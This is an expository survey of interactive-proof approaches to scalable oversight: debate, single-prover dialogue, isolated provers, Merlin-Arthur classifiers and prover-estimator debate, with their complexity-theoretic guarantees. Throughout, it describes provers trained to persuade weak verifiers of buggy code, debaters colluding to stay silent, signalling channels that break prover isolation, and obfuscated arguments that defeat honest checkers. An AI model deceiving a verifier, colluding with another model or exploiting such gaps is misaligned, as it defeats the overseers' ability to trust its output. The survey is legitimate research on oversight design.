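# Debate, single-prover and multi-prover protocols: when adversarial provers help a weak judge learn to verify

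## What does it mean for a weak judge to learn to verify?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. One family of approaches comes from interactive proofs, which complexity theorists and cryptographers developed in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a weak but honest party exchanges messages with a powerful party it has no reason to trust, then decides whether to believe the powerful party's claim. The weak party needs a way of questioning that tends to expose false claims, but it does not have to solve the problem itself. In the classical theory, a mathematician designs the questioning and proves that it works. When both parties are neural networks and the claim is something like "this program does what the customer asked for", usually nobody knows how to write the procedure down, so the weak party has to learn it.

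### One program to check

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) builds its account around program checking. A strong AI system can solve hard programming tasks, but in ways that people find difficult to follow or trust. A weaker, trusted system cannot solve the tasks but must decide whether a given piece of code satisfies the task description. The description is in English and relies on unstated background knowledge, so the paper assumes it is impractical to translate it into the formal language that ordinary verification tools require.

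In one of the transcripts Hammond and Adam-Day print, the task is roughly to find the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers with the largest product and report where it starts and ends. Suppose the description adds that in a tie, the stretch that starts latest wins. A correct program works through the possible stretches from left to right and replaces its current best whenever a new product is at least as large. If "at least as large" is changed to "larger", the program still gives the right answer on every list without ties. But on the list 1, 2 it reports the whole list (product 2) when it should report the 2 alone (product also 2). The bugs in Hammond and Adam-Day's own data resemble this one. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert errors into solutions written by people, and told it to make the code fail on only a small fraction of inputs. The median edit distance was seven.

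The strong system that argues about the program is the prover. The weaker, trusted system that accepts or rejects it is the verifier, or the judge where it is a person or a model without training for the task. Two properties define a good verifier:

- Completeness: if the program is correct and the prover plays well, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the program is wrong, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

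Here ε_c and ε_s are the permitted error rates, and the standard definition requires only that they sum to less than 1. This rules out a verifier that ignores the program and the prover and accepts with some fixed probability p. Such a verifier wrongly rejects correct programs at rate 1 − p and wrongly accepts broken ones at rate p, so its error rates sum to 1. If the sum is below 1, the verifier's decisions depend on whether the program is correct, and in the classical setting repeating the exchange can then reduce the error rates.

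Completeness requires only one good prover to exist, whereas soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one that knows the verifier's weak spots. Both must hold for every program, not just on average. A verifier that judges 99% of programs correctly is still unsound if it always falls for the tie bug. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore consider worst-case loss, the verifier's error rate on the input where it does worst, alongside average error.

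Learned systems rarely meet the full definition, and some researchers openly weaken it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) require only that no "sneaky" prover from the same model family can fool the verifier. They reason that the verifier only has to withstand the models people actually take answers from. This is a sensible engineering target, but it leaves open whether the verifier would withstand a new model.

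### Who speaks, who sees what, who wants what

In the shortest protocol, the prover and verifier both see the description and the program, the prover sends a single message, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier earns reward for a correct verdict, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the program works. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) chose this incentive in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* because a prover that always argues "yes" helps the verifier when "yes" is true and works against it when "yes" is false. On one of their tasks, deciding whether an image contains a blue plus sign, the two networks developed a convention without being given one. The prover sends the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier looks there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch,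 and the verifier looks there and rejects.

The blue plus is an easy case because a single pointer is enough to decide the answer. The product program is harder because a prover defending the buggy version can write a fluent paragraph about loops and running products without mentioning ties, and the verifier has no way to ask about them.

Single-prover dialogue keeps the same rewards but lets the verifier ask a question, read the answer, and repeat until it is ready to decide or reaches a limit. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, the prompt warns the verifier of a 50% chance of a subtle bug, and a separate prompt tells the prover to keep arguing for acceptance no matter what. In the transcript about products, which comes from after training, the verifier asked how the code handles ties, negative numbers, the starting value of the running product and a list with a single element. The prover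 gave general reassurances, and the verifier accepted. Although the protocol allowed it, the verifier never asked what the program returns on a particular list, which is the sort of answer a weak verifier could check by hand.

In debate the verifier gets help with finding the flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the original game in five steps:

1. Two agents see a question.
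2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

In program checking, one prover argues for accepting the program and the other for rejecting it. Hammond and Adam-Day also let the verifier question both provers, and let everyone read everything. The prover arguing against the buggy program only has to mention the list 1, 2. The verifier would probably never have found that list itself, but it can trace two numbers through the code. Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

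Researchers have since loosened the rule that debaters must defend fixed sides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other opposes it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) goes further with proposer-critic debate, in which a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic can agree or disagree, and both can win or both can lose.

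"Multi-agent debate" is a different method, in which several models discuss a question and vote to make their answers more accurate. It has no weaker judge who must decide whom to believe.

The isolated-provers protocol also uses two provers, but both want the verifier to accept. They may agree on a strategy beforehand and share a source of randomness. Once the questioning starts, neither can see what the verifier asks the other or what the other replies, like two suspects interviewed by police in separate rooms. The verifier might ask one prover what the program returns on the list 1, 2, and ask the other what happens at the comparison step when two products are equal. If both are improvising to defend the buggy version, their answers may contradict each other.

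In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, the verifier receives a single piece of evidence without being told whether a helpful or a hostile prover chose it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls the verifier Arthur, the helpful prover Merlin and the hostile one Morgana. Either prover selects part of the input, such as a patch of an image, and Arthur must name the class from that part or answer "Don't know!". Merlin succeeds when Arthur names the right class. Morgana succeeds when he names a wrong one, so "Don't know!" counts as a success for Arthur against her.

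Their example shows why a helpful prover alone is not enough. Every photograph shows either a boat or an island, and all of them contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would soon classify perfectly from patches that carry no information about the class. Morgana breaks this private code by sending a patch of sky from a photograph of a boat. Since Arthur can't tell who sent the patch, he has to stop trusting sea and sky, and Merlin has to switch to evidence that distinguishes boats from islands. In Hammond and Adam-Day's adaptation, a coin toss decides which prover writes, and the verifier sees the full input as well as the message.

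Consultancy comes from experiments with judges and serves mainly as a baseline for debate. In the version used by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one consultant argues to the judge for an answer the experimenter has assigned, and the judge can ask questions. The moves are nearly the same as in the single-prover dialogue, but the dialogue's prover always argues for acceptance, whereas a consultant may have to argue for either verdict. Experimenters typically assign the wrong answer half the time. Critics object that this forces the consultant to argue for false answers, and open consultancy removes that requirement by letting the consultant pick the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of a chatbot has much the same structure, since one model argues for its answer and one person decides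 whether to accept it.

| Protocol (name in Hammond and Adam-Day) | Provers | Rounds | What the provers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message protocol (adp) | 1 | One message, then the verdict | Acceptance, whatever the truth |
| Single-prover dialogue (nip) | 1 | Several, led by the verifier's questions | Acceptance, whatever the truth |
| Debate (debate) | 2 | Several | Each wants the verifier to side with it against the other |
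| Isolated-provers protocol (mnip) | 2, unable to communicate | Several, with separate questioning | Both want acceptance, whatever the truth |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier (mac) | 2, of whom one speaks | One message, then the verdict | Merlin wants the right answer, Morgana a wrong one |
| Consultancy (not among their protocols) | 1 | Usually several | Agreement with an assigned answer, or with its own choice in open consultancy |

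### Two senses of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has two senses in this literature. In the weaker sense, a prover is adversarial if its interests differ from the verifier's. Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition of a prover-verifier game requires that the objectives of provers and verifiers are not fully aligned, though they may be partly aligned. For example, if the prover's objective is acceptance and the verifier's is to find the truth, their objectives conflict only over the buggy version of the product program, not the correct one. Almost every protocol in the table is adversarial in this sense, including those with a single prover.

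In the stronger sense of "adversarial", the provers work against each other, as they clearly do in debate. The isolated-provers protocol has two provers but is not adversarial in this sense, since both win or lose together. Merlin and Morgana fall somewhere in between, because their goals are opposed but they never answer each other, and Arthur only ever sees one message. "Opposing prover" is a less ambiguous name for an agent whose job is to argue against another prover.

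Conflict between prover and verifier gives the verifier a reason to check the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, presumably because they had never seen a misleading message. A capable second prover that argues the other side has an incentive to look for flaws. It also has an incentive to allege flaws that aren't there, because its reward for arguing "reject" doesn't depend on whether the program is broken. So showing that a verifier benefits from facing an untrustworthy prover doesn't show that it also benefits from a second, opposing prover.

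### Who does the learning

Studies of these protocols also differ in which agents they train. Hammond and Adam-Day train both the provers and the verifier. In their code experiment, GPT-4o plays the provers and GPT-4o-mini plays the verifier. They train both models with eight rounds of expert iteration, fine-tuning each model after every round on its own attempts that earned reward. Anil et al. and Kirchner et al. also train both sides. For comparison, Hammond and Adam-Day also train a verifier without a prover.

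Other researchers train only the provers. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss an experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael in which the provers learn from winning debates, and work by Amit and colleagues on "self-proving models", which learn to convince a fixed, hand-made verifier. Researchers also differ on which model is the prover. The 2026 paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training a translator to rewrite a solution in checkable form while leaving the model that produced the solution unchanged.

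Elasky and colleagues prompt existing models, without training either side, and measure how well the judge does. *Trust but Verify* (2026) does the same, and warns that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to its exchange, in which neither side is trained.

These choices change what a result can show. An experiment with an untrained judge measures how a model or person with ordinary reading habits copes with persuasion. Even if debate doesn't help that judge, it might have helped one that had practised on debates with feedback. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Kenton and colleagues gave the lack of training as one possible reason for the limited benefit they saw. Training only the provers carries the opposite risk, because a prover rewarded for acceptance learns to be convincing and can learn to convince an untrained judge of things that are wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day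 acknowledge in their ethics statement that the method involves training a strong model to mislead a weaker one at least part of the time.

### What replaces the proof checker

A hand-written proof checker applies fixed rules to test whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines, and it rejects the proof at the first line that doesn't. Its designers can show that it never accepts a false theorem, and their argument covers every possible prover because it depends only on the rules.

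A learned verifier has no hand-written rules for questioning provers or judging their answers. People still decide who speaks when, who can read what, and who earns reward for what, but the verifier has to learn which questions to ask about the product program, what a satisfactory answer looks like, and when an evasive answer is a reason to reject. Hammond and Adam-Day hypothesise that this is how interactive proofs are most likely to scale to real machine-learning systems. Learning is appealing in their example because the description is in English and no complete set of rules exists. The drawback is that researchers have to estimate soundness instead of proving it as a theorem about the verifier. Wäldchen and colleagues measure completeness and soundness directly on test data, since they consider modern networks too complex for guarantees based on a realistic number of training examples.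 Test data can cover many programs, but only the provers that someone has thought to try. Anil and colleagues therefore added a harsher test, in which they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to convince it. Their verifiers withstood this test, though only small algorithmic tasks were involved.

The verifier needs examples with known answers to learn. Formally, each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y records whether "accept" is the right verdict. In program checking, x is a description together with a program. Hammond and Adam-Day's dataset has 4,877 programming questions with two solutions each, one correct and one with an inserted bug. Test cases confirm that the bug makes the program fail. The labels are needed for reward, because without y nobody could tell which of the verifier's verdicts to reinforce. The verifier doesn't see the label when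 it decides, and the goal is for it to do well later on programs that have no label.

A verifier learns fairly little from labels on its final verdicts. It learns that it should have rejected the product program, but must discover for itself that a question about ties would have exposed the bug. Training on transcripts of an ideal verifier might teach it more, but this does not always work. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that check a chain of reasoning step by step as another model produces it. It proves that when that model reacts to the verifier's feedback, such imitation can fail in a case where a verifier that learns through interaction succeeds. This may be because the imitator's first mistake leads to an exchange unlike any in the ideal transcripts.

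The original debate proposal does not need ground-truth labels. Irving and colleagues have a human judge pick the winner, and the debaters train on that verdict. Where human time is too expensive, they suggest training a model to predict the human's verdict, so the model learns from human judgments and any errors in them. Debate can therefore be used for questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a long contract protects the client. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses drafting such documents as its example of a task where training has to rely on few human judgments. Unlike a verifier that learns from ground truth, the human judge in Irving and colleagues' game gets no correction after being fooled, so the honest debater has to expose the lie before the verdict.

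## How much can each protocol verify in principle?

Complexity theorists measure a protocol by the problems it lets a weak verifier decide reliably. They assume a verifier that works fast and can toss coins, and provers with unlimited computing power. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps may grow like the square or cube of the input's length but may not double with every added symbol. They also assume the best possible verifier for each problem, without asking how anyone would find it. On these assumptions Hammond and Adam-Day rank the protocols as follows, from weakest to strongest:

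| Protocol | Class | What the class contains, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message protocol | NP | Problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a fast computer can check |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | MA | The same, but the checker may toss coins and occasionally err |
| Single-prover dialogue | PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
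| Debate | PSPACE | The same as for single-prover dialogue |
| Isolated-provers protocol | NEXP | Problems where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long |

A verifier can in principle decide exactly the same problems through single-prover dialogue, where it questions one prover, as through debate, where it hears two provers argue. Any justification for adding an opposing prover must therefore come from outside this table.

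Each class contains the ones above it, but in most cases it is only conjectured to be larger. Babai, Fortnow and Lund point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that NP is provably smaller than NEXP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time without help. Few theorists expect P and PSPACE to be equal, but if they were, neither a dialogue nor a debate would let the judge verify more than it could alone.

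### One message

Suppose somebody did write a formal specification for the product program, and that its input is always a list of 20 whole numbers between −9 and 9. If the program fails on some list, that list is a short proof that it fails. There is no obvious short proof that the program works on every list, because there are about 4 × 10²⁵ lists and the prover can't write down the program's output on each. Some correct programs do have a short proof of correctness, but nobody knows how to guarantee one for every correct program. This is a problem for the single-message protocol, because its prover always argues for acceptance and so has to prove that the program works on every list.

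MA also lets the verifier toss coins. For example, if a prover claims to have split a huge polynomial into two factors, the verifier can plug in a random number and check whether the product of the factors matches. A false factorisation passes only if the number is one of the few where the two sides agree. The standard definition of MA has just one prover, because the soundness condition already covers every message a hostile prover could send. The Merlin-Arthur classifier therefore ranks above the single-message protocol because of the coins, not because of Morgana. Many theorists suspect that even the coins add no power, and that MA equals NP.

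### One prover and a secret coin

Questions help more, provided the prover can't predict them. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. If they are not, nobody knows a short proof that works in general, but a verifier can still find out by playing a game:

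1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels on the dots and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.

Suppose one graph is a path of four dots and the other is a star, with one dot joined to the other three. After shuffling, the star still has a dot joined to three others and the path doesn't, so the prover always answers correctly. Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are paths with different labels. A shuffled path is equally likely to have come from either one, so however powerful the prover is, it can only guess which graph was shuffled, and it is right half the time. It passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty.

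With four dots the verifier could compare the graphs itself. No known method is guaranteed to compare large graphs in polynomial time, but in the game the verifier has to do little more than some shuffling. It becomes convinced without receiving anything that looks like a proof. The coin must stay secret, because a prover that sees it can pass every round even when the graphs are identical.

This game only handles graphs. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir found a method that covers all of PSPACE, a result called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Babai and colleagues explain a version of its main step, which turns a logical claim into arithmetic so that the verifier can use random numbers to catch a lie. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the prover claims that two of the four combinations make "x and y" true, when only one does. In arithmetic, "x and y" becomes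 the product xy, so the prover is claiming that the four products add up to 2.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is x, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover needs them to add up to 2, so it has to send a different formula, say 2x.
2. The verifier draws a random number from 1 to 100, say 37, and sets x to it. The prover's formula gives 74, where the true value is 37.
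3. The verifier asks for the product as a formula in y, with x fixed at 37. The true formula is 37y. The prover needs the values at 0 and 1 to add up to 74, so it sends 74y.
4. The verifier draws another random number, say 12. The prover's formula gives 888. The verifier works out 37 × 12 = 444 for itself and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if the verifier draws a random number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. All these formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 100 per draw and 2 in 100 overall. Real formulas have more variables and need random numbers from a larger range, but each lie still forces the prover to lie about something smaller, until the verifier can compute the sum itself.

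To claim that the product program works on every list is to claim that the number of failing lists is zero. With a formal specification, a verifier could in principle check that claim by questioning one prover, though a single message from the prover generally wouldn't be enough. But the method needs a formula into which the verifier can put numbers like 37, and neither an English description nor a person's judgment provides one.

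### Debate as a game

Suppose Alice argues that there is an x from 1 to 80 such that, for every y from 1 to 5, x + y is not prime, and Bob argues that there isn't. Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, and the verifier checks whether x + y is prime. The verifier therefore checks only one of the 400 pairs of x and y. If Alice chooses 23, Bob can only reach 24, 25, 26, 27 or 28. None of these is prime, so he loses.

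The claim becomes false if y can go up to 7. If Alice chooses 23 again, Bob answers 6, and the verifier finds that 29 is prime. Bob also has a winning answer to every other x up to 80. The verifier doesn't need to know any of this, because each player has a reason to find a winning move.

Longer claims alternate "for some" and "for every" many times, and each alternation gives one debater another move. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough moves, optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE, a result usually written DEBATE = PSPACE. A judge who hears no statements can decide only problems in P, and hearing one statement extends this to NP. Each further statement adds one level in a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. Reaching all of PSPACE takes a number of statements that grows with the size of the question, so the full result doesn't apply to a debate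 capped at three statements, even with perfect debaters.

Their example, a count of primes, shows why debate and single-prover dialogue can verify the same problems. Alice says how many primes lie below 1,024 and how many of those lie below 512. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, much as in the earlier arithmetic with xy. Bob, who knows the true counts, picks a half she has counted wrongly. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after ten splits they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the verifier checks. With a single prover, the verifier uses random numbers in place of Bob's choices. More generally, Babai and colleagues describe PSPACE as the problems a verifier can decide by watching one player choose the "for some" moves and an opponent choose the "for every" moves, and they say coin tosses can replace the opponent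 without any loss of power.

The tie hides some differences in what the verifier has to do. In debate, the verifier can be entirely predictable. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also read very little. There, Alice writes out every elementary step of the computation that a judge would need to perform, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three bits of Alice's work. For a computation of m steps this takes log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The paper's headline figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is the minimum for any problem that depends on its whole input, and a long computation takes more. Letting the judge toss coins hardly lowers that minimum, because a judge who may err a third of the time still has to read at least log₂(n)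 − 3 bits for an input of n bits.

Condon and colleagues (1995) had found that a judge with a modest number of coin tosses needs to read only a constant number of bits of a debate, however large the problem. The two results differ partly because Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count the bits it reads from the input.

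The tie also depends on both debaters seeing everything. If the verifier can question each debater privately and keep the answers from the other, the power of debate rises to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits the proof of this to Feige and Kilian. In Hammond and Adam-Day's debate protocol, everyone reads everything, so the right class is PSPACE.

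### Two provers who can't compare notes

The top place in the ranking goes to a protocol in which the provers don't oppose each other at all. A small example shows what the verifier gains from keeping them apart. Take two statements, x and y, which can each be true or false, and four conditions, or clauses:

- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

Every way of setting x and y breaks exactly one clause. The provers nevertheless claim to have a setting that satisfies all four.

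The verifier picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for the values of its two variables, x and y. Then it picks one of the two variables at random and asks the second prover for that variable's value. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers give the same value for the shared variable.

The second prover hears only "x" or only "y", so its answers form one fixed setting, say both true. That setting makes the clause "not x or not y" false. To satisfy this clause, the first prover must change at least one of the two values. The verifier picks this clause with probability 1/4 and then asks about a changed value with probability at least 1/2. So it catches the lie with probability at least 1/8 in each round, and the provers pass 35 rounds less than 1% of the time. For a formula with m clauses of three variables each, the same reasoning gives a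 probability of at least 1/(3m) per round.

This check fails if the provers can talk during the questioning. The second prover can learn which clause the first was asked about and how it answered, then repeat the same value, so the verifier never catches them. A single prover that answers both questions can do the same because it remembers its first answer. Provers that talk freely are in effect one prover, so the protocol can verify only problems in PSPACE.

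Isolating the provers prevents their answers from adapting to earlier questions. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier with isolated provers can decide exactly the problems it could decide by consulting a book of answers written in full before the first question. The book can be exponentially long, since the verifier only looks up a few entries. The protocol can't go beyond NEXP because the book itself is an exponentially long proof of any "yes" answer.

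Babai and colleagues proved that isolated provers can reach all of NEXP, a result known as MIP = NEXP (the M stands for "multi-prover"). The clause test isn't enough for this, because if a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, a chance of 1/(3m) per round is too small to be useful. Instead, the provers encode the answer book as the values of a polynomial. Just as two different lines cross at most once, two different polynomials of low degree disagree almost everywhere. A lie about one clause therefore changes values throughout the book, and a few random look-ups will probably find it. Much of their paper deals with checking that the book contains such a polynomial, or something close to one.

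The provers may plan together beforehand, because the soundness condition covers every pair of strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day accordingly treat the pair as one player choosing a joint plan. The provers can therefore be two copies of the same language model, and their agreement helps when the claim is true, because honest provers must give consistent answers. But a shared conversation history, or a file that both can edit during the questioning, would break the protocol. Babai and colleagues also consider whether provers could signal through the timing of their messages, and suggest fixing the schedule in advance.

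The provers only have to be kept apart during each round. Babai and colleagues stress that their error bound still holds if the provers talk between rounds, because the next round's questions are new and random. Asking all the rounds' questions at once is riskier. Each prover would see all its questions before answering any, so the verifier can't simply multiply together each round's chance of missing a cheating prover. Fortnow and colleagues once claimed that such parallel rounds behave as if they were independent, but later withdrew the claim.

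### Why the verifier has to gamble

If the graph verifier always chose its graphs in the same order, a prover could memorise the order and pass with identical graphs. In general, a prover that faces a predictable verifier can work out every question beforehand and write down the whole conversation as a single message. The verifier would only have to check that its own side of the conversation is right, so the protocol could decide only problems in NP. The same limit applies to isolated provers when the verifier is predictable, and Babai and colleagues conclude that isolated provers are strictly more powerful when the verifier tosses coins.

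The verifier also has to tolerate a small risk of accepting a false claim (soundness error). If it never accepted one, whatever its coin tosses, then any conversation that ended in acceptance would prove the claim. The prover could send one such conversation along with the coin tosses that produced it, so the protocol could again verify no more than a single message can. Hammond and Adam-Day raise this objection to the theory behind Anil and colleagues' single-message protocol, which requires zero soundness error. Requiring that the verifier never reject a true claim when the prover plays well, as in the graph game, wouldn't reduce what one prover can establish.

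In Irving and colleagues' theorem, debate under optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, even though the judge tosses no coins and never errs. This is possible because an opponent chooses half of the moves, so the prover can't write the whole conversation in advance.

This matters for language models because people can set them to always choose the likeliest next word. A verifier that runs this way asks the same first question about the product program every time, so a prover trained against it could prepare a reassuring answer about ties in advance.

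### What the ranking leaves out

The provers in these theorems have unlimited computing power, which real provers lack. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) says the original debate result assumes that an honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues called their original complexity results "analogies only" and didn't expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

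Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer. Someone who only needs to check programs of up to fifty lines faces a finite set of cases, and can't infer from NEXP ranking above PSPACE which protocol makes fewer mistakes on that set.

For a verifier that learns, the biggest omission in these results is how it learns what to ask. In every example above, a person designed the questions. The isolated-provers protocol reaches NEXP because its verifier asks both provers about the same variable and compares their answers. A trained verifier might instead ask one prover about ties and the other about negative numbers, and never find a contradiction. It would then gain nothing from isolating the provers, even though the protocol's rules were the same. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that the field still lacks results on how the amount of training data and the agents'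 abilities affect what a weak verifier can learn to check.

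## What must be true of the provers for the guarantees to hold?

In the theorems above, the verifier could always work out the last step for itself, such as computing 37 × 12 or checking whether a particular number is prime. When the question is whether a contract protects the client, the last step is a lawyer's judgment about a clause. Theorists model such a judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that the provers and verifier can query but whose inner workings they can't inspect. A database or the web can also serve as an oracle. A theorem relativises if it holds no matter which oracle the computation uses.

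This requirement means the ranking of the protocols is no longer guaranteed. The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativises, but Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the theorems for single-prover dialogue (IP = PSPACE) and isolated provers (MIP = NEXP) don't. So once some steps depend on human judgment, single-prover dialogue is no longer guaranteed to match debate, and the theorem that puts isolated provers at the top no longer applies.

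### When a step asks a person

Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. Clause 612 is bad, but a single prover claims that all the clauses are fine. In the arithmetic with xy, one lie changed a whole formula, so the verifier could expose it at almost any random number. No such formula links a lawyer's verdicts, so the verifier can't infer her verdict on clause 612 from her verdict on clause 611, or ask her about a point between them. It has to show her actual clauses, and if it picks 40 at random, it finds the bad one only 4% of the time.

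Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no relativising single-prover protocol works for all computations. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain why in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the oracle's answers are random and the result depends on all of them, the verifier has to check every answer, so the prover saves it no work.

In a debate, Bob reads the contract and objects to clause 612, so the lawyer reads only that clause. Her verdicts can be unconnected because Bob tells her where to look. This is the main theoretical argument for debate over a single prover. Chen, Kalai and Xi quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as claiming that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize".

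That is a strong demand, since real people aren't arbitrary oracles. Their judgments follow patterns that a protocol might exploit. Guan and colleagues note that both classical theorems still hold if everyone can also query an extended version of the oracle, a low-degree polynomial that accepts inputs like 37. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, find it implausible that such methods could apply to human judgment, because one would essentially have to "read the code" behind it.

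### What debate assumes in return

Chen, Kalai and Xi say debate requires that the debaters have the right incentives, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last requirement especially worrying. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted.

In the theorems, "truthful" describes a debater's strategy. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can win by pointing out what is wrong with it, but the theorems don't show that he will. If he has agreed with Alice to keep quiet, or overlooks clause 612, the judge hears no objection and accepts the contract. Supporters of debate reply that Bob doesn't have to be honest by character, because he earns reward for an objection that holds up. This replaces the assumption that Bob is honest with the assumption that training on this reward leads him to find and raise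 the objection.

In Irving and colleagues' theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they are equally able. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped the assumption of unlimited power in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. As in the earlier debate over a million-step computation, Alice writes out every step and Bob disputes one, but her steps now include the verdicts she says the lawyer would give. For the contract, Alice writes 1,000 verdicts and the lawyer reads one clause. Bob's work stays manageable because he only has to check the steps Alice has written.

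The drawback is that Alice has to write out every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. The debater defending it would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. An argument that splits into ten parts at each of nine levels has a billion items at the lowest level.

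People also disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Doubly-efficient debate has a version for such oracles, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes".
2. She and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two together decide the answer, so neither of them can control it.
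3. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.
4. The verifier then samples that step many times, asking the oracle again each time if the step is a judgment, and rules against Alice if her probability was too far off.

This version requires that small errors in the probabilities have only a limited effect on the final result, measured by a constant K. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is large: the formula gives about 20 million even for K = 1. The proof only required the number to be fixed, so a real dispute might take far fewer.

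### Flaws that nobody can find

In recursive debate, Alice doesn't have to write everything out, because she only splits up the subclaim that Bob disputes, as in the count of primes. But Bob has to know which subclaim is false, and sometimes he can't find out which one it is, even when he is sure that one of them is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Barnes, who described the problem in 2020. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two randomly chosen primes. She divides the smaller numbers (except 1) into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so they know at least one range contains a factor. But nobody knows a practical way to find it, and the RSA encryption system relies on this. Bob can only guess a range, and he has to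 guess right again each time the chosen range is subdivided. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so the lie takes her almost no effort.

In an obfuscated argument, Bob loses even though he is honest and as able as Alice, because he can't find the flaw. Changing who wins when Bob finds no flaw doesn't help the judge. If Alice wins, she can get false claims accepted by obfuscating. If Bob wins, Alice loses even when her claim is true, because a correct argument has no flaw to find.

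Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, and they think some debates are likely to become obfuscated over time. The original theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore factor any number.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscation, no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true:

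1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule works out what this implies for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she bet, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
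5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process from her bet onwards, starting from Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

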